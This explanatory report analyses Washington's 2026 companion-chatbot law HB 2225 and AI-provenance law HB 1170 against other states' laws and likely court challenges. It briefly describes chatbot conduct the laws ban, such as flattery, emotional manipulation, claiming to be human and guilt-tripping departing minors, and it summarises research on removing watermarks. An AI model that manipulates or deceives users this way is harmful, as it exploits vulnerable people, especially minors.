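The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle-area nonprofit, campaigned for both laws Ferguson signed on March 24. Technology executives Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha founded it because they were concerned about the lack of oversight of AI training data, according to GeekWire's *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency*. Eleveld is a former submarine officer who, according to the coalition's own biography, led the spin-off of Ekata, which Mastercard later bought.

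Public records only partly show who funds the Transparency Coalition. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai*, a profile based on US tax filings, lists a single grant in 2025, of $32,500 from the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy, which would hardly cover one salary. The group also asks for tax-deductible donations on its *Support us* page, but such tax filings do not identify individual donors.

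The coalition can claim to have helped with HB 2225 but not to have written it, since the bill came from the governor's office. KIRO 7 reports that the coalition "provided policy and technical expertise" on both bills, but it gives no example, and its mistake about the medical disclaimer suggests that it didn't check the final text. Pincus is a better source because he attended the hearings, although he is an advocate too. He records that Jaisimha testified in support of the House bill, and he said in his own testimony on the Senate version that Jaisimha had mentioned confusion over the definitions. The Senate replaced the main definition about three weeks later, but CCIA and Pincus had also complained about it.

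The evidence is stronger for HB 1170. The Transparency Coalition describes that bill as a high priority in *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right*. Tom Kemp, who proposed the California law on which HB 1170 is modeled, called the coalition the main civil society group advocating for the bill and also called its members his friends (Kemp, in *State of Washington Looks to Make AI More Transparent*). Independent reporting at least confirms that the group took part early. Stang (2025), in *Washington lawmakers weigh new artificial intelligence regulations*, describes Jaisimha holding up a pack of gum at a House hearing and telling legislators that people knew more about the gum's ingredients than about AI models.

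Washington Retail instead credits the bill's improvements to talks between the sponsor and business groups, and doesn't mention the coalition. Both accounts are self-serving, but they are compatible, because the coalition pushed for a bill and business groups later negotiated its limits.

### HB 1170 and the bill that failed

HB 1170, on labelling AI-generated media, took much longer to pass. Representative Clyde Shavers introduced it for the 2025 session with Cindy Ryu as co-sponsor, but it stalled that year. Nickelsburg reports that Ferguson asked legislators to write it, but the bill was already a year old by the 2026 session, so his support may have revived it.

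The Washington Technology Industry Association opposed HB 1170 too. At a January 2026 hearing, Harris argued that watermarks are not a simple solution because people can remove them, The Daily Herald reported. On March 4, the Senate adopted an amendment that also required government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (Washington State Legislature, *1170-S2.E AMS ENGR S5869.E*, 2026). WaTech, the state's technology agency, called this a "surprise addition" in its *March 2026 Privacy Points* (2026). By March 9, both HB 1170 and HB 2225 were "on the cusp" of passing, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The legislature finished work on both before it adjourned on March 12.

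A broader AI bill, HB 2157, did not pass. It would have regulated "high-risk" systems and required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by software that helps make decisions about things like hiring, housing or loans. The same House committee heard both HB 2157 and HB 2225 on January 14. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Testifies Against Proposed AI Regulation in Washington State* (2026) objected to HB 2157's reporting requirements and to letting individuals sue.

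HB 2225 also lets individuals sue, so the right to sue can't by itself explain why only one of the two bills passed. The governor supported the chatbot bill, which placed fewer demands on ordinary businesses and addressed a fear that many parents already had. Many bills were also competing for legislators' time. *Washington Legislature Grapples with Slew of Bills Regulating AI* (Sundberg, 2026) counts at least 14 AI bills in the session, and most of them failed.

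## How does the law differ from those of California, New York, Oregon and other states?

When Governor Ferguson signed HB 2225 in March 2026, Washington had stricter rules for minors than California or New York. Both states have since passed stricter laws of their own. According to a comparison published on Mondaq that spring, Washington had "the strongest protections for general audience users and minors alike". That is no longer true for minors, though it is still partly true for adults. Tobey and colleagues point out that Washington goes furthest in stopping chatbots from claiming to be human, because its rule protects users of every age, while several other states protect only minors.

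### Twelve states by September 2026

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on September 1, 2026. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York added laws in the autumn, but the count stays at twelve because it already included both states.

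Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists 15 states with chatbot laws. The list includes Maine, New Hampshire and Utah because it also covers laws on mental health chatbots and on chatbots in general. A later edition (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states for the year, so most bills have not become law.

All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. According to Gluck and Fryc, Connecticut and Georgia require notices for minors at the same hourly interval as Washington. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions than Washington. Their laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so operators there can't argue about what counts as a "relationship".

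### The four statutes side by side

New York acted first. Article 47 of its General Business Law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the main model for Washington's bill, took effect on January 1, 2026. Oregon's governor signed the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) a week after Ferguson signed HB 2225. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the Oregon law's effective date as January 1, 2027, the same as Washington's.

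California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. New York's governor signed S9051B on October 28, according to Levy's Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The table includes both laws.

| | Washington | California | New York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2027 | SB 243: January 1, 2026. SB 1119: January 1, 2027, but mostly July 1, 2027 | Article 47: November 5, 2025. S9051B: January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
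| Definition | Gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship | Much the same, but must also be capable of meeting social needs | Article 47: remembers users, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains personal dialogue. S9051B: any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses | Simulates a relationship through the three behaviors in article 47 |
| Notice to all users | At the start, then every 3 hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start (once a day is enough), then every 3 hours | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human |
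| Crisis protocol | Detect, refer, prevent harmful content; includes eating disorders | Refer, prevent harmful content | Detect, refer | Detect with evidence-based methods, link to 988, follow up, prevent harmful content |
| Duties toward minors | Hourly notice; reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulation | Determine ages or protect everyone; from July 2027, risk assessments, time limits, parental controls and reasonable measures against 14 behaviors | Twelve features banned; operator must check age before offering them to anyone | Break reminder every 3 hours; reasonable measures against sexual content, simulated romance, guilt and rewards for use |
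| Reporting | Protocol and referral count, on website and in app | Protocol online; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | None | Protocol and referral count online by December 31 each year |
| Who can sue | Attorney general; individuals who lost money or property | Individuals; also public prosecutors under SB 1119 | Attorney general | Individuals |
| Damages and penalties | Actual damages, which a court may increase; penalties usually up to $7,500 per violation | SB 243: at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119: actual damages; penalties up to $15,000 per child for each violation | Up to $15,000 a day under article 47; up to $25,000 per violation under S9051B | At least $1,000 per violation |

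### Which products each state covers

A general assistant with memory is probably a companion chatbot under Washington's law, and it may be one under California's. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a system can do. Oregon's law and New York's article 47 cover only systems that ask unprompted emotional questions, as Washington's bill did before the February rewrite, so they don't cover an assistant that only answers what people ask.

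The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it can sustain a relationship. This definition is wider than Washington's and plainly covers ChatGPT.

The states also treat business bots differently. California exempts a bot used only for customer service, however friendly it is. Washington exempts such a bot unless it both sustains a relationship and is likely to stir emotion. New York's S9051B exempts a service bot only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A shoe store's bot that will also write a birthday poem if asked is therefore exempt in Washington but not in New York, where the store would have to restrict the bot or follow the rules on minors.

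### New York's twelve banned features

S9051B forbids operators to give minors a chatbot with any of these features:

- suggesting that it is human or alive, or feels human emotions
- claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions
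- using health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings
- any other feature simulating companionship, or deceiving minors, that the attorney general bans by regulation
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy about the chats, isolation or avoiding help
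- putting engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- sexually explicit content

The eight manipulative engagement techniques in Washington's law all involve an emotional relationship, but several of the bans in New York's S9051B do not, including those on offering personal opinions and implying a professional relationship. A chatbot arguably offers a personal opinion when it tells a 16-year-old "I think your second paragraph is stronger," and it implies a professional relationship when it introduces itself as "your math tutor." S9051B has no school exemption like the one in Washington's law.

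The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools and in effect shut minors out of useful technology. That seems too strong, since an operator can make a chatbot that explains algebra without flattery or a persona. But the wording is loose. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's attorney general can clarify the bans through regulations, but no agency has been told to do that for Washington's law.

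Washington also requires only reasonable measures, whereas S9051B bans providing the features at all, a ban the law firm Fox Rothschild described as a first among the states. An operator could still argue that a single flattering reply is an accident and not a "design feature", the statute's term, but the definition weakens that defense because it covers a feature that produces such output "at any point" in an interaction.

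### California's assessments, audits and time limits

California's new law is less absolute than Washington's about what a chatbot says but requires operators to do much more internal work (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets minors use a companion chatbot must assess its risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must then reduce the risks it finds, document how, and publish a child safety policy.

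SB 1119 also brings back the independent audits that California dropped from SB 243. An auditor could check, for example, whether an operator tested its safeguards, which Washington's referral count doesn't show. Operators already on the market need their first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. The attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so the audits will probably not cover most dedicated companion apps before then.

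For minors, the app must by default turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, end a session after one hour, and limit chatting to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. Operators can let users aged 16 or 17 reopen an old chat, as long as the app doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. Washington, by contrast, sets no time limit and allows memory at any age.

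California's list of 14 behaviors that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent overlaps heavily with Washington's. California includes some that Washington lacks, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious or attempting to diagnose or treat a child. California also states that its list does not stop a chatbot from giving children information about abuse or neglect. Washington's law has no such clause, though one would help in the case of the teenager with a violent father. Washington is more explicit about chatbots that act abandoned when the user says goodbye.

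#### A gap from January to July

In California, SB 1119 will leave users known to be minors with less protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. SB 243 required operators who knew a user was a minor to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. SB 1119 deletes these duties on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement rules don't start until July 1.

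This was probably an accident. Another bill could have kept the old duties in some form, but it stalled. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that it went to the Assembly's inactive file on August 30. Until July, operators in California must still have a crisis protocol, warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled. General consumer protection law also still applies.

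### Finding out who is a minor

Washington's protections for minors apply if the operator knows a user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors. Oregon's test is wider and also covers cases where the operator "has reason to believe" a user is a minor. Hints such as a user mentioning a chemistry test may be enough, but the operator still has no duty to look for them.

California and New York do require operators to check users' ages. California's rule, which takes effect on January 1, lets operators skip the check if they protect every user as if they were a child. Eichen and Leong explain that an app will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or the app store. For a chatbot in a web browser, the operator must meet a standard that the state's attorney general is still writing. The draft accepts facial analysis and government ID but not a user's own statement of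 their age.

In New York, an operator can't offer any of the twelve features until it has checked that the user isn't a minor. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, describes this as giving every user a child's version "until proven an adult". An operator must offer more than one way to check, including one that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the information afterwards. The Business Council complained that these checks contradict the bill's definition of a covered minor, which depends on actual knowledge. The final text still has both, but they can work together because an operator can't offer the features if it knows that a user is a minor or if it hasn't checked.

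#### Colorado's duty to estimate

Colorado requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach features that can produce sexually explicit content. According to Eichen and Leong, draft rules that Colorado's attorney general released in August suggest that largely the same techniques will meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

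The main advantage of Colorado's approach over Washington's is that operators can't avoid their duties by not asking users' ages. Suppose 10,000 minors use an app and 4,000 of them entered an adult's birth date. Washington's special protections would cover the other 6,000, plus any of the 4,000 who later reveal their age. If an operator in Colorado estimates ages and misses 12% of minors, the rate reported for OpenAI's system in March 2026, it would identify about 3,520 of the 4,000 and miss 480. The number missed could be higher, since teenagers who lie about their age may also hide it in other ways.

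The cost is less privacy for everyone, including adults, which Washington's law avoids.

#### Connecticut's test of what is foreseeable

Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. Washington's law instead judges operators by how hard they tried to prevent harmful interactions. Connecticut's list of such interactions is longer than those of other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

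If an operator ran 10,000 test conversations on accounts marked as belonging to teenagers and the chatbot made a romantic advance in three, the testing and the low rate would help show in Washington that the operator's measures were reasonable. In Connecticut, if romantic advances are among the listed interactions, the same results would help a plaintiff or the state show that the harm was foreseeable. Skipping the tests wouldn't necessarily help the operator, because a court can find a harm foreseeable even if the operator never looked for it.

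Connecticut's test has the advantage of settling whether minors may use a product before any child does, without requiring proof that the company's internal efforts fell short. But almost any language model is capable of almost any kind of conversation if a user pushes hard enough, so the test, read literally, could keep nearly all of them from minors. A court may well read "capable of" to mean capable in ordinary use with the safeguards on, which would bring Connecticut's law closer to Washington's. Until one does, the safest course for an operator in Connecticut is to exclude minors.

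### Where the right to sue is worth more

Stricter rules don't always give users a better legal claim. If a chatbot pressured a 15-year-old into buying $600 of virtual gifts, she could recover up to $1,800 plus her attorney's fee in Washington. California's SB 1119 bans the same tactic but allows a private suit over financial harm only if the loss is more than $1,000. New York's laws don't let individuals sue, and Oregon's law doesn't mention purchases.

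Suppose a chatbot user spent nothing but became so distressed that she stopped going to school. Washington's law gives her no claim. Oregon lets anyone who suffers "other injury in fact" sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July, she could also sue in California for her actual damages if her distress was serious.

Public enforcement varies as much. New York's attorney general can ask a court to make an operator give up its profits and destroy both unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Oregon's law gives the state's attorney general no role, as the law firm Miller Nash notes, so the state's case against OpenAI has to rest on other laws.

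### One app, four 16-year-olds

Suppose a companion app has a 16-year-old user in each of the four states, and each gave their real birth date. On the morning of Friday, January 1, 2027, each tells the chatbot about a quarrel at home. On Saturday, each chats with it from 1:00 to 4:30 pm without a break and says during the chat that they want to die.

In **Washington**, the app must show the notice every hour from 1:00 to 4:00. It must refer the teenager to crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The chatbot may bring up Friday's quarrel, but the operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from flirting, or from sounding hurt when the teenager leaves at 4:30.

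The **Oregon** app must disclose that its output is artificial, and by 4:00 it must suggest a break and repeat the disclosure. It must link to the 988 lifeline or, because the user is under 25, to an accredited youth helpline. If the teenager keeps talking about suicide, the app must give a further response based on clinical best practices. Oregon bars flirting and guilt-tripping in much the same way as Washington does, and the chatbot may remember the quarrel.

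In **New York**, article 47 requires a notice at 1:00 and 4:00 and a referral to crisis services. S9051B bans the chatbot from mentioning the quarrel, because the quarrel is a personal matter from an earlier session. The chatbot also can't call itself the user's friend, play a human character or offer its own opinion of the mother. A company with a separate teen product might argue that article 47 no longer covers that product, since S9051B bans the unprompted emotional questions a chatbot must ask to meet article 47's definition. If the argument succeeded, the teen product would not need a crisis protocol. A court would probably resist that result, but S9051B doesn't itself require a referral.

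**California** requires the least that day. The operator must have a way to determine users' ages, warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and refer the teenager to crisis services. No rule specific to chatbots requires a break reminder or forbids a romantic reply. Six months later, the same chat would have to end at 2:00 unless a parent had changed the settings.

### Could one national product satisfy all four?

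Mostly, yes. Morgan Lewis (2026) warned in the spring that following California's law would not be enough in Washington or Oregon, and after the autumn laws no single state's rules are enough everywhere. But an operator can take the strictest rule on each point:

- **Notices:** tell every user at the start and every three hours that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. For minors, do it hourly and suggest a break.
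- **Crises:** link to 988 for any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, use clinicians' advice on what to do next, and add suitable help for eating disorders.
- **Minors:** remove New York's twelve features, add Washington's and Oregon's remaining rules, and apply California's defaults from July.
- **Publication:** post the protocol and last year's referral count on the website and in the app on January 1.

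Age checks are harder to unify. California requires app operators to use the age signal from the operating system. That signal may not be enough in New York if it only repeats the age someone entered when setting up the phone, because New York lets operators accept a user's own word only when the user claims to be a minor. A national app would need both the signal and a stronger check for anyone who says they are an adult. Its operator would also have to file a separate yearly report with California, because a public web page doesn't meet the state's reporting requirement.

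The most serious conflict is over whether an app may remember a user's crisis. Oregon requires a further response when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. If a teenager returns the next evening, the app has to remember the first crisis to recognize the second. New York forbids using what a minor said about their mental health in an earlier session and, unlike California's rule on memory, makes no exception for safety. A national app could avoid the conflict by giving the fuller response every time, but it still couldn't ask a New York teenager whether they had called the hotline the night before.

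A chatbot that met the strictest rules would also be a poor companion, with no romance, no affection and little memory. Some operators will prefer to block minors everywhere, as Character.AI did with back-and-forth chats, or to offer different versions by state. New York's ban does not apply to users physically outside the state, so a teenager in Portland could keep a chatbot that remembers her. If she traveled to New York, the app would have to detect her location and stop using what she had told it at home.

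## What does HB 1170, the AI content law signed the same day, require?

HB 1170 requires companies with large AI image, audio or video generators to include provenance data in the generators' output. This data, usually hidden in the file, helps people check whether the company's AI made or altered the content. The law doesn't require a label that people can see or hear. It also doesn't expressly require a tool for checking content, though Axios reported that it does.

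HB 1170 takes effect on February 1, 2027, a month after HB 2225. It requires marks on AI-generated media for people who come across it later and may not know which app produced it, whereas HB 2225 governs live conversations between a chatbot and its user.

### Which companies and media

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), as enacted, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has over 1,000,000 monthly users and is open to consumers in Washington for personal use. The threshold is based on users, so it includes people with free accounts, although KIRO 7 describes it as a million subscribers.

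The law's wording counts users anywhere and requires only that the system be publicly accessible in Washington. But a note attached to the Senate's rewrite of the bill, the Washington State Legislature's *1170-S2.E AMS WM S5869.1* (2026), describes the threshold as a million monthly users within the state. Few image generators would reach that number, which is about one in eight residents. A court would probably follow the law's wording over the note. Summit Law Group's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* adds that it is unclear how to count users across several products. If 600,000 people use a company's image generator and another 600,000 use its video generator, the company may be covered only if the two count as one system.

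The law covers images, audio and video but not text, so a picture from ChatGPT needs a mark but an essay doesn't. It also covers media that the AI has "materially altered". Erasing a person from a news photo would probably count, but cropping, resizing, applying filters and adjusting brightness do not.

The provenance duties don't apply to state, local and tribal governments, or to systems used only for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. The law also exempts products that provide "exclusively video game or interactive experiences", including online shops. If "interactive" had its ordinary meaning, this exemption would cover every image generator that responds to prompts, and the law would apply to almost nothing.

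The exemption for business-to-business licensing could matter more. If a company licenses its image model to a greeting-card app with 200,000 users, the license is exempt and the app is below the threshold, so perhaps nobody has to mark the app's pictures.

### What is mandatory and what is optional

| Measure | Status under HB 1170 |
|---|---|
| Provenance data in the file | Mandatory, as far as commercially and technically reasonable |
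| Making the data hard to remove | Mandatory, by commercially and technically reasonable methods |
| A label people can see or hear | Optional |
| A tool for checking files | Not expressly required |
| Information that identifies a person | Optional |

The House passed a stricter version that would have required companies to provide a checking tool and offer users the option of a visible label, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). The Senate removed both requirements.

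A floor amendment, *1170-S2.E AMS LIIA S5937.1* (Liias, 2026), may have partly restored the tool. Under it, the provenance data "must allow a user to assess" whether the company's AI made or materially altered the content. Anyone can read some kinds of provenance data with free software, but others need a detector that only the company has. A company that relied on a secret watermark and did not share the detector would have trouble showing that users could make that assessment.

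Axios reported that a watermark imposed on an image could by itself satisfy the law. This is plausible for a visible mark if it identifies the company's system and is hard to remove.

The law doesn't define "commercially and technically reasonable". The phrase lets a company argue that marking a file would cost too much or that the technology isn't good enough. For ordinary still images, a company with a million users would struggle to make either argument, because the standards and tools already exist. A company would have a stronger case with live audio, which may have nowhere to store metadata.

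A company meets its duty to make the data hard to remove if it uses a common technical standard for watermarking or metadata, such as C2PA. C2PA metadata is easy to remove, so a company can comply even if taking a screenshot removes its data.

### How signed metadata works

C2PA is a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry standards body. It attaches cryptographically signed metadata to a file, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026). The metadata can record which camera or software produced the file and whether AI was involved.

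When an AI system creates a picture, its software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the picture's data changes. The software puts the hash in a record of how the picture was made and signs the record with the company's secret key. A viewer's software can later recalculate the hash and use the company's public key to check the signature. If someone has edited the picture or the record, the check fails. But if someone deletes the whole record, the picture looks like any other file without metadata.

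The record can also identify someone who wants to remain anonymous. *c2pa* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to leak footage anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, and its C2PA data might reveal who she is even though she used no AI. HB 1170 can't require a company to include information about an identifiable person, but it doesn't forbid the company from doing so.

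### How an invisible watermark works

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture itself. For example, software can use a secret random pattern to choose half the pixels, make those one step brighter on a scale from 0 to 255, and make the rest one step darker. People can't see a change this small.

To check for the watermark, a detector adds up the brightness of the first half and subtracts that of the second. In an unmarked picture, the two sums nearly cancel, typically leaving a difference of less than 100,000. In a marked picture, the difference is about 1,000,000. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the watermark still contributes about 250,000, while the chance difference is typically below 50,000, so the detector can still find the watermark if it can line up the pattern.

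Resizing and compression make this harder. Newer systems use neural networks trained to hide a pattern that survives such changes and to detect it afterwards.

### One image, from creation to repost

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a Seattle ferry on fire. The company adds C2PA metadata, an invisible watermark and a small visible label in the corner, which is more than HB 1170 requires. The person posts a screenshot of the picture, which a stranger then crops and reposts.

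| Step | C2PA metadata | Invisible watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the original file | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Taking a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| Uploading the screenshot | Already lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| Cropping and reposting | Already lost | May survive | Lost if cropped out |

The screenshot is a new file that copies what is on the screen, so it includes the watermark and the label but not the metadata. If the person had uploaded the original file, the platform could have read the metadata and shown its own label. But platforms often strip metadata when they process uploads. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

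A company can combine the two methods by keeping a copy of the C2PA record online and hiding the record's reference number in the watermark. A detector could then read the number from the screenshot and look up the record. HB 1170 allows this but doesn't require it.

Platforms have since done more to label AI content. *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated, and *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram is putting more responsibility on creators to label their posts. Automatic tags and creators' labels can help when the provenance data is gone, but detectors can misidentify posts and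 creators may not label theirs honestly.

### Can people remove the watermark on purpose?

Opponents told a House committee that relying on removable watermarks would give users "a false sense of security", according to the summary of testimony in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). Research confirms that people can remove many watermarks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked images and had an AI model rebuild them. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks made with RivaGAN, a particularly resilient method, while older attacks removed no more than 3%. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked several kinds of watermark without access to the detectors, and the detection rate fell to 43% even for the most resistant kind.

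Newer watermarks may do better. The results suggest that a good watermark will survive most screenshots and reposts but not a skilled attempt to remove it. HB 1170 doesn't penalize someone who removes a watermark, because its duties apply only to the company that made the AI system.

The House rejected an amendment, *1170-S2 AMH PENN WEHL 333* (Penner, 2026), that would have suspended the bill's duties until the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a final standard for hidden provenance data.

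### Who enforces it

Only Washington's attorney general can enforce HB 1170's provenance duties. As under HB 2225, a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the Consumer Protection Act, but individuals can't sue over a violation of HB 1170, even if they lost money. Someone whose face or voice appears in a deepfake may be able to sue under a separate Washington law, which, according to Axios, covers unauthorized AI-generated uses of a person's voice or image.

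The act's usual penalties of up to $7,500 per violation apply. As with HB 2225, the total depends on how a court counts violations, and companies get no grace period to fix a problem. Under HB 1170, a court might count each unmarked picture as one violation.

The enacted law has no $100,000 maximum fine per company, although a later edition of the Washington State Legislature's Senate report describes one. The figure comes from an earlier committee amendment, *1170-S2.E AMS ENET S5579.1* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), which never became part of the bill and would have applied the maximum only to companies that disobeyed a court order.

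#### Government chatbots

HB 1170 also requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, even when that is obvious. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be on a separate page behind a link. The requirement applies regardless of the number of users. It is in a different chapter of state law from the provenance rules, so the attorney general's power to enforce those rules doesn't cover it. The law also sets no penalty for agencies that don't comply.

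### Has California already made companies do this?

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect on August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the original version, which applied to AI systems with more than a million monthly users and required hidden data, the option of a visible label, and a free detection tool. On September 30, California rewrote the act through SB 1000, effective immediately. The text published by CalMatters (2026) removes the user threshold and the visible-label option.

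| | Washington's HB 1170 | California's act after SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Over 1,000,000 monthly users | Any number of users |
| What the hidden data must show | Whether the company's AI made or materially altered the content | Company, system and version, time and date, unique identifier, whether created or altered |
| Resistance to removal | Reasonable methods; a common standard is enough | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" |
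| Visible label | Optional | Optional |
| Free checking tool | Not expressly required | Required |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel |
| Penalty | Up to $7,500 per violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

California requires hidden data "to the extent it is technically feasible", so cost is a weaker reason for omitting it there than in Washington. A company that meets California's standard will usually meet Washington's too. One exception is a system designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities, which California exempts until 2029 and Washington doesn't.

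From January 1, 2027, California will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and bar them from knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). Users would see the ferry picture's provenance data if someone uploaded the original file, but not if they uploaded a screenshot without its metadata. HB 1170 has no rules for platforms, so Washington users will benefit only if platforms make the same changes outside California.

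The European Union also has rules on marking AI-generated media. Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the working group on the EU's marking code, who say its rules align with California's. A global company may therefore need little new engineering to comply with HB 1170.

### When both Washington laws apply

A companion app with two million users that sends AI-generated selfies of its characters could be subject to both laws. HB 2225 requires the app to tell the user during the chat that the character isn't human. If the user saves a selfie and sends it to a friend, the friend won't see that notice. HB 1170 requires the selfie to contain provenance data, which the friend could check if it wasn't removed when the image was saved or sent.

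The app's operator might argue that the app is exempt from HB 1170 as an exclusively "interactive experience". This argument is stronger than it would be for an ordinary image generator, because the pictures are part of a role-play, but it is weaker if users can save the pictures and share them elsewhere. HB 2225 would apply either way. It would also apply to a similar app with only 500 users, which HB 1170 doesn't cover.

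## Could the courts or the federal government stop the law?

Neither the courts nor the federal government is likely to block all of HB 2225, but a court could well block some of its limits on what a chatbot says to minors. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over HB 2225 or any other state's companion chatbot law. Members of Congress have drafted several plans to override state AI laws, but none appears to have passed.

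### Who might sue, and what they would have to show

The most likely challenger is NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. It regularly sues states over laws on children's use of the internet. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that it sued New York on November 13, 2026, over mandatory warnings on social media. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports further suits over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law.

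A challenger would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. The challenger would have to show that it is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Waiting to sue can make that harm harder to show. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes a ruling that a loss of First Amendment rights no longer counted as irreparable because the plaintiff had waited almost three months to sue. Operators have had HB 2225's final text since March, though they could argue that the law can't hurt them until January.

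Striking down the whole law would be difficult. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice challenged a California law on websites that children are likely to use. It challenged the law on its face, meaning in general and not just as it applied to particular companies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Washington, lifted the injunction against the whole California law because NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content and hadn't shown how the law would affect other services children might use, such as ride-hailing and ticket sales.

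A challenge to HB 2225 as a whole would face the same problem. The challenger would have to show how the law applies to the full range of chatbots it covers, including romantic companions, ChatGPT and running coaches, and that applying it is unconstitutional in a substantial share of those cases. A company could more easily challenge the law as it applies to its own chatbot, but winning would protect only that company.

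Even a successful challenge might not protect every operator. When a federal judge blocked an Arkansas social media law in April, the order covered only NetChoice's members (Mealey's, *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors' Social Media Access Law*, 2026). An order against Washington's attorney general also wouldn't normally stop individuals from suing under the Consumer Protection Act. An operator would have to raise a constitutional defense in each case, perhaps before a state judge, who doesn't have to follow Ninth Circuit rulings.

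### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment limits HB 2225's rules on what a chatbot says only if the chatbot's output is protected speech. The best-known ruling on this question came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

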